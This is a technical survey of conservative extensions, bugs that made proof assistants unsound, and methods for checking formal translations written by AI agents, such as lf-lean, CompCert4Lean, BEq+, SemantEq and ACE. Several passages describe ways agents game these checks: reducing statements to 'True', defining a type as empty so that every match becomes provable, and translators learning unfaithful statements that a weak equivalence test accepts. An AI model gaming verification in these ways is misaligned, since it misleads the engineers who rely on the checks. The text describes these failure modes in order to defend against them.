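Sentences in the two-variable fragment may use only the variables x and y, but may reuse them. In the guarded fragment, every quantifier needs a basic formula that links its variables, as in "every tank y *that has a pipe from x*". For sentences that meet both restrictions, the check is 2ExpTime-complete. Its worst-case time grows roughly like 2^(2^n) with the length n of the input, which is about 4 billion for n = 5 and more than 10^19 for n = 6.

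With only one of the restrictions, a program can still decide every proof obligation, but none can decide whether an extension adds anything. For the guarded fragment, Jung and colleagues prove this with a *register machine*, a simple program with two counters that it can raise, lower and test for zero. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a machine halts. The proof turns each machine into an old theory and an extension:

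1. The old theory says that the machine starts with both counters at zero and that every state except the final one has a next state. It does not say that the counters change correctly.
2. The extension adds new predicates and says that either the run goes on forever or there is a mistake in a counter somewhere.
3. If the machine never halts, every model of the old theory contains an endless run or a mistake, so we can extend it. The extension is conservative.
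4. If the machine halts, some model of the old theory contains its correct, finite run, and we can't extend this model. A sentence in the old vocabulary describes the run, and the extension rules that sentence out. The extension is not conservative.

So a program that decided conservativity would also decide whether the machine halts. In these fragments, a search can still find every addition by going through the sentences of the old language and deciding for each one whether the new theory implies it and whether the old theory does. But the search can't confirm every conservative extension.

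The undecidability of conservativity also limits forgetting, which means computing the strongest consequence of the new theory in the old vocabulary. If a program could always do this, we could decide conservativity by checking whether the old theory entails the result. So no such program can exist for a logic in which consequence is decidable but conservativity is not.

The model version is usually even harder to decide. Jung and colleagues cite a proof that it is undecidable for some description logics without "not" or "or", which are among the weakest in use.

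### Specifications about time

Engineers often write safety specifications in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which adds operators such as "always" and "next" to propositional logic. A model in LTL is an infinite sequence of states, so checking one state at a time is no longer enough, because an addition to the specification may concern how states follow one another.

Suppose heat in the new tank moves downwards, so the new world model also contains the axiom

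always (TopHot → next BottomHot).

Any single state that the old theory allows still extends to the new vocabulary. But if Hot is translated as "top only", at least one old record does not. In that record, the tank is hot at the first moment, with high pressure and an open valve, and then cold at normal pressure forever. The translation makes the top hot at the first moment, so the bottom is hot at the second, and the pressure is therefore high, which contradicts the record. The new theory has added "always (Hot → next HighPressure)". If Hot is translated as "top or bottom", the new theory adds nothing, because we can extend any old record by letting the bottom be the hot part and keeping the top cold.

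A program can always decide this check for LTL, and the proof and model versions give the same answer. To see why they agree, suppose that some old record satisfies the old theory but cannot be extended to satisfy the new one.

1. A finite automaton that reads endless sequences can recognise the set of all such records. We can build automata for both theories, and the operations we need to combine them, including dropping the new variables, all give automata of the same kind.
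2. If such an automaton accepts any sequence, it accepts one that eventually repeats a block of some length k forever.
3. LTL can describe this repeating record exactly. We list its states up to the end of the first block, and say that from the start of that block on, each variable always has the same value as it will have k moments later.
4. The new theory implies the negation of this description, because the record does not extend. The old theory does not imply it, because the record satisfies the old theory.

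Whenever the model version fails, the proof version fails too. A program can test for this by building the automata and checking whether the last one accepts anything. The automata may be exponentially large in the length of the specification, so the test can need exponential memory.

This check works even when LTL can't express the result of forgetting a variable, because it compares automata and doesn't need the result as a formula. For example, suppose the new theory has a variable Tick that is true at every other moment, starting with the first, and requires the valve to be open whenever Tick is true. Forgetting Tick leaves the requirement that the valve is open at every other moment, which LTL can't express.

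The result does not extend to specifications that combine "always" with "every tank". Kurucz and colleagues prove that, even with a single variable for objects, the check is undecidable for logics including the modal logic S5, in which "always" means "at all times". A plant with a fixed list of tanks avoids this problem, because we can replace a sentence about "every tank" with a separate sentence for each tank.

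### Following the structure of the text

Even when no algorithm can decide conservativity, a tool can recognise common patterns that guarantee it. Roggenbach and Schröder give such rules for CASL specifications. For instance, explicit definitions are conservative, and so is a new data type built from constructors, provided it has at least one element.

Another rule covers axioms of the form "if these facts hold, so does that one". If the conclusions concern only new predicates, the extension is conservative, because we can make the new predicates true of everything. This rule does not apply to the warning light, because Hot → Warning has a new predicate in its conclusion but Warning → HighPressure has an old one. We can still prove the extension conservative if someone first thinks of the definition Warning ↔ Hot. Adding that definition is conservative and, with the old world model, implies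 both axioms. The extension with the two axioms is then conservative too, by the rule that any weaker extension included in a conservative one is also conservative.

A tool can apply most of the rules just by inspecting the text. The CASL library's specification of characters has about 1,000 lines and 800 axioms, most of which are definitions. If we assume that the specification of natural numbers is consistent, the rules reduce the rest to a sort of numbers up to 255 and a sort with one character for each of these numbers. CASL does not allow empty sorts, so a theorem prover is needed to show that some number is at most 255, but no other step requires one. Roggenbach and Schröder think handling all 800 axioms by theorem proving alone would be nearly impossible. But their rules are far from complete, so a specification may be consistent even when the rules fail to show it.

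*CCC*, by Lüth, Roggenbach and Schröder, presents the CASL Consistency Checker, a program that implements these rules. A small core contains the rules, and the programming language's type system prevents any other part of the program from declaring something proved. The checker is now mainly of historical interest. According to the University of Bremen, its source version needs Isabelle99-2 and not "the newer Isabelle2002".

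Hets also has a conservativity checker, which Codescu and Mossakowski use in *Refinement trees* to help check whether a design can be built. In one example, they divide the control system of a steam boiler into components, one of which has to work with *any* correct implementation of the specification for the boiler's messages. This is possible only if the component's specification is a conservative extension of the message specification, because otherwise it would rule out some correct implementations. Hets can pass the remaining obligations to SAT solvers, automatic provers such as SPASS and Vampire, or Isabelle.

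### The DOLCE ontology

The largest test of this approach is the consistency proof in *A Modular Consistency Proof for DOLCE* (Kutz and Mossakowski, 2011). DOLCE is an ontology of very general categories, such as objects, processes and qualities, with several hundred first-order axioms. Automatic model finders failed even on small sections of it. They found no model of its theory of parts and wholes with more than four basic parts, and several weeks of computing did not produce a model of the full ontology.

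Kutz and Mossakowski therefore split the ontology into 38 pieces. One piece, about intervals of time, depends on no other, and a model finder found a model for it directly. Each of the other 37 builds on earlier pieces and needs a proof that it extends them conservatively. To prove this, they defined each piece's new symbols in terms of the earlier ones and showed that its new axioms then followed as theorems. They also had to join models of different pieces at 18 points, and Hets checked automatically that the models were compatible.

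People still had to choose the pieces, which was the hardest part. The first attempt followed the ontology's own structure and failed late, because some axioms about dependence linked distant parts of it. Kutz and Mossakowski started again from the most specific categories and worked upwards. They also had to strengthen some of the pieces, as one sometimes has to strengthen a claim to prove it by induction. For example, they required ten categories to contain an "eternal" object, present at all times.

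An easier proof was available, because DOLCE has a model in which most of its categories are empty. Its designers rightly do not accept such a model, since, like the tank that is always cold, it does not show whether the interesting cases are possible.

The work also revealed a possible design flaw. DOLCE divides processes into events and "statives", such as states, and requires any two processes to have a sum. The sum of an event and a stative must therefore be one or the other, but the ontology doesn't determine which. Kutz and Mossakowski doubt that a search for one large model would have revealed this, since the ontology is consistent anyway.

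### Allowing only safe definitions

Proof assistants based on higher-order logic (HOL), such as HOL4, HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL, largely avoid the check. Their users normally add two kinds of definition instead of axioms. A new constant gets an equation c = t, where t does not contain c. A new type consists of the elements of an existing type that satisfy some condition, and the user has to prove that at least one element does. The program only has to check the form of each definition, because a general theorem guarantees that definitions of these forms are safe.

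Andrew Pitts proved early on that every standard model of a HOL theory extends to a model of any new definitions. The corresponding result for proofs is that if we start from HOL's basic axioms, no combination of constant and type definitions lets us prove anything new in the old vocabulary. Kunčar and Popescu proved this only in 2018, in *Safety and Conservativity of Definitions in HOL and Isabelle/HOL*. Their proof shows how to remove the definitions from any theorem. We can replace a defined constant with its definition, but HOL has no expression to put in place of a defined type. Instead, we replace each quantifier over the defined type with one over the original type, restricted to elements that satisfy the defining condition.

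The guarantee holds only if no one has added other axioms. Kunčar and Popescu repeat an example by Markus Wenzel, the lead developer of Isabelle, in which someone adds the axiom that no type has exactly three elements. This is consistent with HOL's basic axioms, because the size of every finite type built from the two truth values is a power of two. A definition of a type with the elements 0, 1 and 2 is well-formed, but it contradicts the added axiom.

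Pitts's theorem does not rule out this example. In his standard models, every non-empty part of a type can serve as a type, so there are always types with three elements. The axiom therefore has no standard models, and the theorem does not constrain it. The model version of conservativity does not imply the proof version here, because HOL is not complete for standard models.

In a world model written in HOL as a list of axioms, new constants are still safe, but new types may not be. Isabelle users can avoid the problem by writing the world model as a locale, because a locale's assumptions are conditions on its theorems and not axioms of the logic.

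Checking that definitions are safe is also only part of checking a translation. If the engineers define Hot as TopHot ∨ BottomHot, the definition adds nothing to the *new* world model. But the new world model may still imply more than the old one, for instance that the tank is never hot, and Isabelle will accept the definition anyway. To check for such additions, the engineers can instead define TopHot and BottomHot in terms of Hot and use Isabelle to verify that this gives a retraction.

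### How overloading broke Isabelle's guarantee

Isabelle/HOL extends ordinary HOL with *overloading*, which lets one constant have different definitions for different types. Users can write + for the addition of numbers, vectors and polynomials, and much of Isabelle's library depends on this. But overloading also let contradictory definitions into the system, as *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL* (Kunčar and Popescu, 2019) recounts.

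Steven Obua found that Isabelle2005 hardly checked overloaded definitions at all. It accepted a constant c with these two definitions:

- For a pair of a list and an element, c is the value of c for the list with the element added at the front.
- For a list, c is the *opposite* of the value of c for the pair of its tail (the list without its first element) and its first element.

The definitions apply to different types, so they do not overlap. But by the second definition, the value of c for a list with the single element x is the opposite of its value for the pair of the empty list and x. By the first definition, c has the same value for that pair as for the list. So c is true for the list exactly when it is false.

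Obua saw that unfolding the definitions must always end, and wrote an extension that checked for this. No algorithm can decide in general whether the unfolding ends, so Wenzel built a simpler check into Isabelle2007 that accepts fewer definitions but always gives an answer.

Neither check followed dependencies that pass through types. In 2014, Kunčar and Popescu found that Isabelle still accepted the following:

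1. Declare a truth value c without defining it yet.
2. Define a type T whose elements are "true" and c.
3. Define c as "T has more than one element".

If c is true, T has only one element, so c is false. If c is false, T has two elements, so c is true. The definitions of T and c refer to each other, but the check missed this because it tracked only constants.

Isabelle2016 fixed this by tracking dependencies through types as well as constants. Kunčar and Popescu proved that definitions are consistent if they do not overlap and every chain of these dependencies ends. Their 2018 paper proved the stronger result that such definitions are conservative over HOL's basic axioms.

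Over other theories, even a harmless overloaded definition may prove new sentences about old symbols. For example, if a theory has already declared a constant c for all types, a later definition that sets c to true at the type of truth values proves a new sentence about c. Gengelbach, Åman Pohjola and Weber (2021), in *Mechanisation of Model-theoretic Conservative Extension for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading*, therefore prove a more limited result, that symbols that do not depend on the new definition can keep their meaning. An earlier version of this result relied on mistaken assumptions in the work of Kunčar and Popescu, so the new proof was checked in HOL4.

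*A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (2020) gives a machine-checked proof of consistency that confirmed Kunčar and Popescu's construction but corrected it in a few places. Proof assistants other than Isabelle have also had such problems. Kunčar and Popescu mention that an error in Coq's termination checker made Coq inconsistent with a common additional axiom and went unnoticed for 17 years.

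## Do the checks work on translations written by AI systems?

AI systems can now translate formal texts faster than anyone can read the results, so machines have to do most of the checking. Automated checks work fairly well when they compare the original and the translation part by part, but much less well when they test only whether each original statement and its translation imply each other.

### A textbook translated with proofs

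*Logical Foundations* is a textbook on programming and proof whose chapters are files for Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. Theorem, a company that works on software verification, had AI agents translate the book's 1,276 statements into the language of Lean, another proof assistant. The agents translated definitions and the statements of theorems, but not the theorems' proofs. They also had to prove that each translation matches its original. Theorem's *lf-lean* (2026) describes five steps:

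1. A program called rocq-dove reads the Rocq source and writes the theorem that a correct translation has to satisfy.
2. An AI agent writes the Lean translation.
3. An existing tool, rocq-lean-import, turns the Lean text back into Rocq.
4. The agent proves in Rocq that the original matches the text that came back.
5. A grader checks that the proof is valid, that it proves the theorem from step 1, and that it uses no unapproved assumptions. If it fails, the agent tries again.

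The round trip is necessary because the theorem compares two texts, which have to be in the same language. It also has an advantage over the round trips in a definitional equivalence, where whoever makes the claim chooses both translations. Here a fixed program does the translation back, so an agent can't adjust it to make a bad translation pass. But the proof is about the import tool's output, so a mistake in that tool could hide a mistake in the translation. Westfold's link between Specware and Isabelle had the same weakness in its table of symbols.

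The grader also doesn't let an agent fill in details that the source leaves open in ways that contradict the source's assumptions. Suppose the Rocq source assumes that there are real numbers obeying the usual laws, without constructing them. Without this rule, an agent could define the type of real numbers as empty in Lean and keep the assumption that at least one exists. Every match would then be provable, just as every proof obligation is provable in a target theory without models.

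### What counts as a match

Rocq and Lean give everything a *type*, which serves as its sort. Two types A and B are *isomorphic*, written A ≅ B, if there are functions from each to the other that undo each other. A value a of type A matches a value b of type B if the function from A to B sends a to b.

Isomorphism is not a strong enough check for propositions. In both systems, a proposition is a type whose elements are its proofs. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so a true proposition has exactly one element, and all types with one element are isomorphic. By this standard, 1 = 1 matches 2 = 2. Theorem points out that "True" would also be a valid translation of "my C++ compiler is correct" if the compiler is correct.

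The solution is to require the parts to match as well. Suppose a type has the form F(A, B), where F builds a new type from two others. Its translation must have the form F′(A′, B′), with A ≅ A′ and B ≅ B′, and F′ must correspond to F for all arguments and not just for these:

(C ≅ C′) → (D ≅ D′) → (F(C, D) ≅ F′(C′, D′)).

For example, the type of pairs of natural numbers is isomorphic to the type of natural numbers, because we can list all the pairs and number them. Plain isomorphism would therefore let an agent translate "pair of numbers" as "number". Under the stricter rule, F′ has to give a type isomorphic to the type of pairs for every C and D. If C and D each have two elements, there are four pairs, so an F′ that always gives the natural numbers fails.

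Under the same rule, 2 = 2 is not a valid translation of 1 = 1. The proposition 1 = 1 applies the equality relation to a type and two values, so its translation must apply equality to the counterparts of that type and those values, and 2 is not the counterpart of 1.

By this definition alone, a translation that relabels symbols consistently still passes. There are two isomorphisms between Rocq's truth values and Lean's, and one swaps true and false. A translation that used the swapped version throughout, with "and" turned into "or", would match its original. Hot → Open and Hot → ¬Open were definitionally equivalent for the same reason. In both cases, someone has to specify the translation of a few basic symbols in advance to rule this out.

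### Results and costs

The agents translated 1,237 of the 1,276 statements, or 97%, without help. Of the other 39, six were very difficult and held up the remaining 33. A person solved those six in about 15 hours, and the agents then completed the rest.

Over 90% of the statements depend on earlier ones, and one depends on 61. When an agent had to translate a statement together with everything it depends on, it never succeeded on a statement with more than nine dependencies. Theorem gave the agents the dependencies that had already passed the check, so each task covered only one new statement. The proof assistant confirms that the pieces fit together, so the work can be divided safely, much as theory morphisms can be chained safely.

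About 6,000 lines of Rocq became roughly 25,000 lines of Lean, and it took about 215,000 lines of proof to show that they match. Theorem suspects that the Lean text grew partly because the agents rebuilt standard definitions instead of reusing Lean's own, and partly because they chose longer names and more awkward constructions to match the source exactly. Gross (2026), in *Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean*, calls this a "very big" caveat. Jason Gross, who led the project, explains that the strict test pushes the model towards translations that keep the original's structure but are less idiomatic.

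This is a drawback for a specification because engineers have to be able to read the new text, and a text that follows the structure of the old one may describe the new plant unnaturally. An alternative is to translate mechanically and deal with the unnatural definitions afterwards. *Aligning HOL-Light and Rocq libraries formally* (2026) does this for theorems from HOL Light, without AI. It proves that the translated definitions agree with the ones Rocq users already have, so the translated theorems apply to familiar objects.

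### A port without an equivalence proof

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as the source program allows. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one expert and many parallel AI agents ported CompCert from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. The agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements, then proved all 4,908 recorded obligations in Lean. No theorem connects the Lean text to the Rocq text, so the evidence that they agree comes from tests and reviews by other agents.

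The first review found 1,091 theorem statements that the translation had reduced to "True". All of them had compiled, and they would have been the easiest to prove if the agents had gone straight on to the proofs.

Another error was found only during the proofs. The translation of a theorem about floating-point numbers had dropped two assumptions about the number format. Agents trying to prove the theorem found a counterexample, which Lean confirmed. The counterexample used a format that the original theorem excludes, so it refuted the translation but not the source. A failed proof attempt would not have shown that the translation was wrong, and Wang and colleagues did not let agents change a statement merely because they were stuck.

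The reviewers also rejected a definition that was logically equivalent to the original. The Rocq source defines list membership by two rules, one for the first element and one for the rest, while the translation used a single "there is" formula. Later proofs relied on the two rules and on induction over them, so the agents restored the original form.

In tests, the two compilers produced identical intermediate code for all 18,807 programs compared at the higher optimization level, and 202 translated functions gave identical results on 37.4 million inputs. But such tests apply only to definitions that a computer can run, so they can't check theorem statements. This matters less for CompCert than it would elsewhere, because its main guarantee depends only on the final theorem and the descriptions of C and assembly language. A wrong intermediate statement would make the proof harder or impossible,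 but it would not make the guarantee false. In a safety specification, by contrast, each requirement is part of what the controller has to satisfy.

### Why provable equivalence is too weak

The other methods compare two statements in the same language. When the vocabulary changes, we can still use them by translating the old specification with τ and comparing the result with what an AI system wrote in the new vocabulary. The natural test is to prove that each statement implies the other.

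This test can accept unrelated statements as equivalent when the background theory already proves both. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational", which are both proved in Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib. To show that the first implies the second, we can ignore the first and cite the library's proof of the second, and the same works in reverse. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that 1 + 1 = 2 is now provably equivalent in Lean to Fermat's Last Theorem, because both have Lean proofs.

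Earlier tests avoided this problem by limiting the prover. BEq, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, assumes one statement and tries to prove the other from it. It first searches the library for a single fact that completes the proof, then uses a language model restricted to eleven proof commands. Auguste Poiroux and colleagues replaced the language model with a fixed list of strategies in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) and called the result BEq+.

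*ITPEval* (Wu, George and Anandkumar, 2026) applied a version of BEq to 322 AI translations of competition problems that Lean had accepted as well formed. The check proved 174 of them (54%) equivalent to the reference. In 16 other cases, it proved that the reference implies the translation but could not prove the reverse, which suggests that the translation is weaker.

But these results depend on the prover being weak. The reference statements are mostly true, and a provable statement follows from anything. A strong enough prover would therefore derive the reference from each of the 16 weaker translations too, and the test would no longer detect that they are weaker. Yu and colleagues observed this effect with BEq+ on 2,236 pairs that annotators had labelled non-equivalent. The original BEq+ accepted 2 of them as equivalent. It accepted 4 with a more powerful automatic prover and 16 with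 the language model GPT-5.6 Luna.

It doesn't help much to check that the proof mentions the assumed statement. Li and colleagues describe a pair from a topology exercise. The reference states that two disjoint closed sets in a metric space have disjoint open neighbourhoods. The candidate states only that two closed sets with an empty intersection are disjoint, which is true by definition. One of the proofs behind BEq+'s verdict derives the candidate from the reference as follows:

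1. The intersection is empty, so the sets are disjoint.
2. By the reference, disjoint closed sets have disjoint open neighbourhoods.
3. Sets with disjoint neighbourhoods are disjoint.

The proof uses the reference in step 2, but step 1 has already proved the conclusion.

BEq+ still makes few mistakes on ordinary AI translations, because AI translators rarely produce an unrelated theorem. The weakness becomes serious if someone uses the test to train a translator. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained to pass a test that accepts unfaithful statements will learn to write them.

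### Allowing only certain steps

SemantEq limits the proof instead of the prover. Two statements count as equivalent only if a chain of allowed steps leads from each to the other. There are four kinds of step:

- rearranging the logic without adding or removing any basic claim, for instance by reordering a conjunction;
- rewriting part of the statement with an equation or an "exactly when" fact from the library;
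- adding a new variable, or filling in a value for a variable that ranges over everything;
- weakening the statement, for instance by dropping one half of a conjunction or adding an assumption.

A weakening usually can't be undone, which is why there has to be a chain in each direction.

In one example, a competition problem gives the average of ninety numbers. The reference adds the numbers and multiplies the sum by 1/90, while the candidate divides each number by 90 before adding. Two library equations about fractions and sums turn one statement into the other. These equations show that the statements are equivalent without proving that the average is correct, which the check doesn't require.

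A translation that changes the domain can also pass the test. For example, chains in both directions link "every natural number has property P" and "every integer that is at least 0 has property P". A domain formula produces this kind of translation, so the test is compatible with interpretations that restrict a quantifier.

Li and colleagues prove that without the library facts, the remaining steps can't add a separate truth to a statement. For example, no chain of these steps leads from "0 ≤ x for every natural number x" to "0 ≤ x for every x, and x = x for every x". The proof reinterprets the symbols so that ≤ holds between any two numbers and = between none. The first statement is then true and the second false. Steps that rely only on logic preserve truth under every interpretation, so they can't lead from the first to the second.

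The library facts weaken this guarantee. If the library contains a fact of the form "under condition C, u exactly when v", and C follows from the library alone, rewriting with that fact may connect two statements merely because both are provable. Li and colleagues restrict such uses in their programs, but they describe an acceptance as evidence, not proof, of a faithful rewording.

### How well SemantEq performs

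The main test data come from ProofNetVerif, a collection of 3,752 pairs of Lean statements that Poiroux and colleagues published with BEq+. Each pair contains a reference statement and an AI translation, which a human has judged faithful or unfaithful. Li and colleagues used the 1,303 pairs in its test set that still work in their version of Lean.

Their search program, which uses no AI, accepted 242 of the 369 equivalent pairs and none of the non-equivalent ones. Its *precision* (the share of accepted pairs that are equivalent) was 100%, and its *recall* (the share of equivalent pairs it accepted) was 65.6%. BEq+ accepted 228 equivalent pairs and 10 non-equivalent ones, for a precision of 95.8% and a recall of 61.8%.

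These figures use labels that Li and colleagues had revised. They changed 102 verdicts from equivalent to non-equivalent, and they reviewed 88 of these because their own programs had failed to certify the pairs, which biases the selection. With the original labels, SemantEq still has slightly higher recall, at 51.4% against 48.8%, and its precision is still 100%. Outside the test portion, the researchers know of one pair that the program wrongly accepts.

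SemantEq and BEq+ differed more on 100 non-equivalent pairs that the researchers assembled to provoke errors. Half came from ProofNetVerif, including the ten that BEq+ had wrongly accepted. The other half included candidates that added a claim or were different true theorems. SemantEq accepted none of the 100 pairs, and BEq+ accepted 54. SemantEq's result depends on four audits. One runs before the proof search and rejects a pair if part of the goal is provable without the assumed statement. The other three inspect the proofs that the search finds. Without these audits, SemantEq would have accepted 35 pairs.

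With almost nine times as much computing time, the search program accepted at most three more pairs, because many of the missing proofs need an intermediate object that the program never constructs. A language model can construct one, so Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to write proofs in both directions for 511 pairs, of which 407 were equivalent and 104 were not. Valid proofs in both directions were poor evidence that a pair was equivalent. When the instructions asked for any valid proof, the model proved both directions for 45 of the 104 non-equivalent pairs.

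A second program audits these proofs. It reads the *proof term*, the fully explicit proof that Lean checks, rather than the short script that the model wrote. The proof term shows how each library fact is used. A fact may rewrite the assumed statement into the goal, but it may not prove the goal directly, and every part of the proof must depend on the assumed statement.

| Method | Non-equivalent pairs accepted, of 104 | Equivalent pairs accepted, of 407 |
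|---|---|---|
| BEq+ | 2 | 245 |
| SemantEq, search program | 0 | 266 |
| SemantEq, audit of the model's proofs | 0 | 330 |

The 330 figure is for the best of four sets of instructions, which told the model to derive every part of the goal from the assumed statement. The audit accepted none of the 104 under any of the four sets. So a stronger prover now produces more correct acceptances without changing what an acceptance means.

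Some of the rejected proofs are ingenious. One exercise states that a lower bound of a non-empty set is never greater than an upper bound. The reference covers partial orders, while the candidate covers only linear orders, in which any two elements are comparable. The candidate is less general, but the model still derived the reference from it. It applied the candidate to the truth values, which form a linear order with "false" below "true", and used the truth value of "x ≤ y" as an upper bound. The proof is valid, but the audit rejected it because truth values are not among the objects the reference is about.

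### An assumption that became a claim

A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for all functions on the positive real numbers with certain properties. The reference builds positivity into the type of the function. The candidate uses functions on all real numbers and adds the condition that solutions must be positive on positive numbers. Li and colleagues had a hand-written proof that the two statements are equivalent, and a strong language model also classified them as equivalent.

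The audit still rejected the proofs after four rounds of revision. The remaining fault was that the candidate implies every function in the answer is positive. This is true, but the reference doesn't include it as a claim because its functions are positive by definition. When the researchers moved positivity into an assumption, the audit accepted proofs in both directions.

This distinction is useful in a safety specification because it separates what the world model assumes from what the controller has to ensure, though a mathematician may find it pedantic. The earlier mistake of putting the valve requirement into the tank's world model was the opposite one, because it turned a claim into an assumption.

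### Comparing premises with premises

Yu and colleagues propose structure-aware equivalence, which uses the shape of a statement more directly. It divides each statement into variables, premises and a conclusion. We then have to prove, under a single pairing of the variables, that the premises are equivalent and, separately, that the conclusions are. Where there are no premises, the comparison goes down to the two sides of each equation or inequality.

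The checker, ACE, gives one of three verdicts: equivalent, not equivalent, or inconclusive. Its negative verdicts are more informative than those of BEq+, which may mean only that the search failed. ACE calls a pair not equivalent only if the structures can't match or if it has refuted every possible pairing.

Yu and colleagues built two diagnostic sets of 50 pairs each. One contains pairs of unrelated statements that are both provable, such as n · 1 = n for numbers and s = s for strings. The other contains pairs in which a small edit changes the meaning, such as restricting a theorem about all groups to commutative groups. ACE accepted no pair from either set. LeanScorer, which asks a language model to compare a formal statement with the informal text, accepted 42% of the edited statements. The table gives acceptance rates on the unrelated statements and on ProofNetVerif. Where a rate is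 a range, it covers several provers.

| Method | Unrelated provable pairs | Non-equivalent pairs in ProofNetVerif | Faithful rewordings in ProofNetVerif |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEq+ | 94–96% | 0.1–0.7% | 59–69% |
| LeanScorer | 4% | 5.1% | 81% |
| ACE | 0% | 0.1–0.2% | 57–59% |

ACE is strict, and it certified about 32% of the faithful rewordings as non-equivalent. It may reject a statement that splits one premise into two or replaces a named property with its definition. It also rejects contraposition by design, so "if the valve is shut, the tank is not hot" would not count as a rewording of Hot → Open. A "not equivalent" verdict from ACE therefore often means only that the statements have different structures.

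The method also doesn't fully solve the original problem. It compares conclusions by provable equivalence, and any two conclusions that can be proved without the premises are equivalent. For natural numbers, "if x > 0, then x + 0 = x" and "if x > 0, then x < x + 1" make different claims, but they satisfy the definition because they share a premise and both conclusions always hold. Impossible premises cause the same problem, because any two of them are equivalent.

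### When the reference is wrong

All these tests compare a candidate with a reference and assume that the reference is right, so a candidate that copies a mistake from the reference passes. Li and colleagues cite reviews that found missing assumptions, changed domains and vacuous statements in the references of several widely used collections. When a specification is translated into a new vocabulary, the old specification is the reference, so its errors carry over into the new one.

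The judges don't always agree on what counts as the same statement, either. Yu and colleagues reviewed the pairs that ProofNetVerif labels equivalent and rejected 340 of 1,127, or 30%. Li and colleagues rejected about 22% of the equivalent-labeled pairs in the test portion. Part of the disagreement arises because the original annotators compared each translation with the informal text, and two different formal statements may both be fair readings of the same sentence.

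Experts can catch errors that no comparison with a reference will reveal, but they can't read every translation. miniF2F is a collection of 488 competition problems that people have stated in several proof assistants. In *Minif2f in Rocq*, Viennot, Baudart and colleagues had language models translate it into Rocq, starting with simple prompts and moving to longer conversations that included Rocq's error messages. The models translated 478 problems, or 98%. Experts checked 150 of these translations and found three errors.

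If the sample is representative, about ten of the 478 translations contain an error. That rate is acceptable for a collection of exercises but would not be for a specification with 478 safety requirements, because nobody can locate the remaining errors from the sample. *MiniF2F in Rocq* (2025) reports that the models worked from the informal problem as well as the Lean and Isabelle versions. This was a useful precaution, because an error in one formal version can show up as a disagreement with the other sources.

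### Choosing a theory that leaves the specification open

Provable equivalence is a poor way to compare two statements when the background theory already proves both. Any two theorems in a mathematical library are provably equivalent in that library, even if they mean different things. The test usually works better for a safety specification, which is a requirement on the controller that the world model should neither prove nor refute.

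Suppose an AI system rewrites the tank's specification as TopHot → Open, but the engineers wanted (TopHot ∨ BottomHot) → Open. No prover can prove the two equivalent over the new world model, because they differ when only the bottom is hot. But if the world model implies that the tank is never hot, both specifications are vacuously true, and so is TopHot → ¬Open. All three are then provably equivalent, so the check would accept any of them.

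The same happens if the engineers compare the specifications after they have verified the controller and added its description to the theory. The old requirement is then a theorem, and so is everything else they have proved about the controller, such as "the valve is shut whenever the tank is cold". Each of these theorems is provably equivalent to the safety specification, so the comparison has to use a theory without the controller's description.

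A simple precaution before comparing specifications is to look for two models of the theory, one in which the translated specification is true and one in which it is false. For the tank, both models can have a hot tank at high pressure, with the valve open in one and shut in the other. If either model doesn't exist, the theory already implies the specification or its negation, and a proof of equivalence over that theory is not evidence that the translation is correct.

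This precaution can still miss an addition. Suppose the AI system adds TopHot → HighPressure to the safety specification. The sentence already follows from the world model, so the enlarged specification is equivalent to the original. The addition does no harm until someone revises the world model and drops the axiom it follows from. The controller then becomes responsible for the pressure, which nobody intended.

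The engineers can find such additions by comparing the specifications over a weaker theory. This theory should contain the definitions that connect the two vocabularies, and arithmetic if there are units to convert, but no claims about how the plant behaves. TopHot → HighPressure is not provable in it, so the comparison correctly fails. Some correct rewordings will fail too. If the bottom of the tank never gets hot alone, TopHot → Open is equivalent to (TopHot ∨ BottomHot) → Open, but the weaker theory does not include that fact. The engineers can add it, repeat the comparison, and record that the equivalence depends on it. If they later find the bottom hot while the top is cold, they will know which translation to check again.

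## What would a full check of a translated safety specification involve?

Engineers would need a full check of a translated safety specification for *guaranteed-safe AI*, where every guarantee depends on a world model that may later need revision. In the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, such a system has a world model, a safety specification and a *verifier*, which produces evidence that the system meets the specification in the model. The evidence can be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The AI system may be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can establish that its outputs are safe.

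A proof of this kind provides little assurance if the world model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a backup controller when observations don't fit the model. For example, if the top of the tank is hot while the pressure is normal, the axiom TopHot → HighPressure is false. Someone then has to revise the world model, and if the revision changes the vocabulary, they also have to translate the safety specification into the new vocabulary.

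### Research on changing a world model

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding tools for this approach through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. In its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), ARIA asked for languages in which people can state and verify that two models behave identically, that a coarse model allows everything a detailed one does, or that the behaviour of two models differs by no more than some distance. It also asked for version control under which a small change to a model requires only a small change to the proofs that depend on it. The call lists no requirement that a specification keep its meaning when the vocabulary changes.

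*Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) develops some mathematics that would help with that, a general theory of systems built from parts. Each system interacts with everything else through an interface, and a *map* between two systems expresses that one refines, simplifies or simulates the other. Some earlier theories allowed maps only between systems with the same interface. This one also allows maps between systems with different interfaces, which the tank example needs because a second sensor changes what the controller can observe.

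That theory describes systems, and researchers are still adding a logic for stating and certifying their properties. ARIA's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024) says that participants at a workshop before the call increasingly agreed that systems and specifications belong in two separate mathematical structures, linked by proof certificates. Nachmany (2026), in *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS*, adds certificates to Libkind and Myers's theory for *regular logic*, which has "and" and "there is" but no "or", so it cannot yet express the statement that a hot tank is hot at the top or the bottom. Nachmany's next steps include using stronger logics and working out what happens to certificates under a map from one theory of systems to another.

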